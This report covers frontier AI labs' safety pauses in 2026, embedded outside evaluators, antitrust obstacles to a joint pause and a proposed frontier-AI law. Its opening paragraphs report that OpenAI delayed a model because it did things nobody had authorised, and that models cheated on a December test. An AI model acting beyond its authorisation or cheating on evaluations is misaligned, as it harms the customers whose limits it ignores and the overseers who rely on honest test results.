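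During the second pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the model whose launch Constantin reported it had shelved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its tendency to do things nobody had authorised.

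Fixing that fault also suited the business, because customers do not want agents that ignore their limits. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least of all the models in Gray Swan's December test. The timing was also convenient, because OpenAI confirmed the delay the day before both its developer conference and the signing of the White House accord, although it did so only after The Wall Street Journal had reported the delay.

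### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

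Anthropic also moved staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Dozens of technical employees had already moved from other work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and the company was reassigning more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay, because the reassignments are meant to last indefinitely.

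A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and been about to use its compute for their later training anyway. Another reader replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic could settle the question by letting its outside evaluators confirm the original schedule.

The delay suited the business in at least one way, because theft of the weights would endanger the public and also lose Anthropic its lead. Investors also seem to have liked the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, adding over $70 billion to the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread that weekend, so some buyers may have been reacting to them. Still, Tallarita's worry that investors would punish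 caution did not come true in this case, and a company whose shares rise after a safety delay has less reason to fear the next one.

Anthropic also announced a pause that affected sales more directly, holding back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect people trying to use a model for harm. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Customers could still buy older models, so Anthropic lost only the extra revenue from newer ones. Unlike the training delay, the release pause was a response to a specific problem, since Anthropic had found that its filters were not good enough. After the 11-month gap it had disclosed in August, a serious misuse would have been hard to defend in court.

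### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, estimated that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is low because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods for the run that starts in January, and they can use Anthropic's existing models to speed up that work.

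Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland expects this shorter wait to matter more. Each model helps build the next, so the delays add up. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, AI would take about two weeks longer to match the best human researchers and about four weeks longer to automate nearly all office work. Anthropic has not promised to keep it that long.

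Both estimates depend on a model of how AI accelerates research, and nobody can check them yet. They also measure only the time gained. Better security would be worth having even if it gained no time, because anyone who steals an AI model's weights can remove its safeguards. The estimates give good reason to doubt that the delay slows the race much, but they are a poor measure of its value for safety.

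### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic gave up some secrecy and staff time when it offered in September to admit outside evaluators. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). His pledge is the best example so far of the influence Amodei hopes to have on rivals.

The two companies then delivered different things. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, did not all get the same terms. OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave), Apollo Research (which looks for models that secretly work against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies how models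 work internally).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms of each pilot. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
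| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, their reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on its work | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting the company's commitments under the White House accord and does not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat from a stronger promise. Transluce and OpenAI do intend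 to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction because progress is fastest in models that customers have not seen. It also prevents evaluators from giving rivals the reassurance that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The public won't get an outside opinion on unreleased models, but Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes to it. This partly answers the worry that the committee's part-time directors depend on OpenAI's managers for information.

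OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have improved quickly. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Transluce, by contrast, controls its own report and can say whether redactions affected its conclusions.

Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment from the companies for this work, although both accept free access to models and compute. Refusing payment removes one source of commercial pressure, but a company may still not invite back an evaluator that angers it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole effort may achieve little if findings have little influence on development decisions.

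### What stops a company from doing more alone?

Anthropic's leaders mainly blame their rivals, but Gan's model suggests that restraint by even one company could reduce the danger. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies, but Siddiqui reported that agreement could be hard to reach.

Antitrust law makes a joint pause risky. It forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get worse products. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all agreed to hold back new models for two months, their customers would keep paying for older ones, and no company would have to fear losing subscribers.

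On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not just express similar opinions. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

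In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked competition experts about an antitrust exemption that would let companies discuss the pace of development. Most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could abuse the exemption by using the same meetings to discuss prices.

Antitrust law does not stop a company from delaying its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did, or from publishing its safety methods. It also lets competitors lobby together for new rules. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for Anthropic to prefer legislation to a private agreement with OpenAI, but it does not justify doing nothing until legislation passes.

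### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei outlined a law in November that would require all frontier companies to do several things Anthropic had begun to do voluntarily. Lifland quotes much of the text:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
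- Evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside every frontier company.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government could block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the longer wait would delay AI that matches the best human researchers by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He supports the wait but wants it longer.

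Lifland and Amodei disagree more about how the government should control the overall pace. Amodei considered limiting the compute that companies use for AI research, but preferred blocking a model until its safeguards improve. Johnson reports that Amodei preferred this because it would give companies an incentive to build safer technology. Lifland prefers a limit on research compute because he thinks the science of assessing risk is too weak for officials to avoid contested judgments about individual models. A compute limit would be easier to check, but it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

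Lifland and Amodei also disagree about whether the United States can do this alone. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants to pause research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without a full pause.

### Is it regulatory capture?

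According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping rules for its own benefit. In September, Sacks had praised the same companies for signing the voluntary White House accord.

The charge is plausible because rules often cost small companies a larger share of their revenue than large ones. Suppose testing, audits and resident evaluators cost each frontier company $50 million a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a rival with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. Leading companies may also like a rule that slows everyone equally, because it keeps them ahead.

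Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. A wait before using a much more powerful model for research would first affect the company with the most powerful models, and rivals could use those months to catch up. Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes shielding companies from liability for harm simply because they obeyed the new rules. Companies that want lenient rules normally ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei on both.

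Amodei's plan is only an outline, and lobbyists do most of their work on the details. Sacks's charge will look right if Anthropic asks Congress for a high threshold that exempts its current models, or for licensing rules that only a giant company can meet, but it will be hard to sustain if Anthropic supports a wait so long that it would lose its lead.
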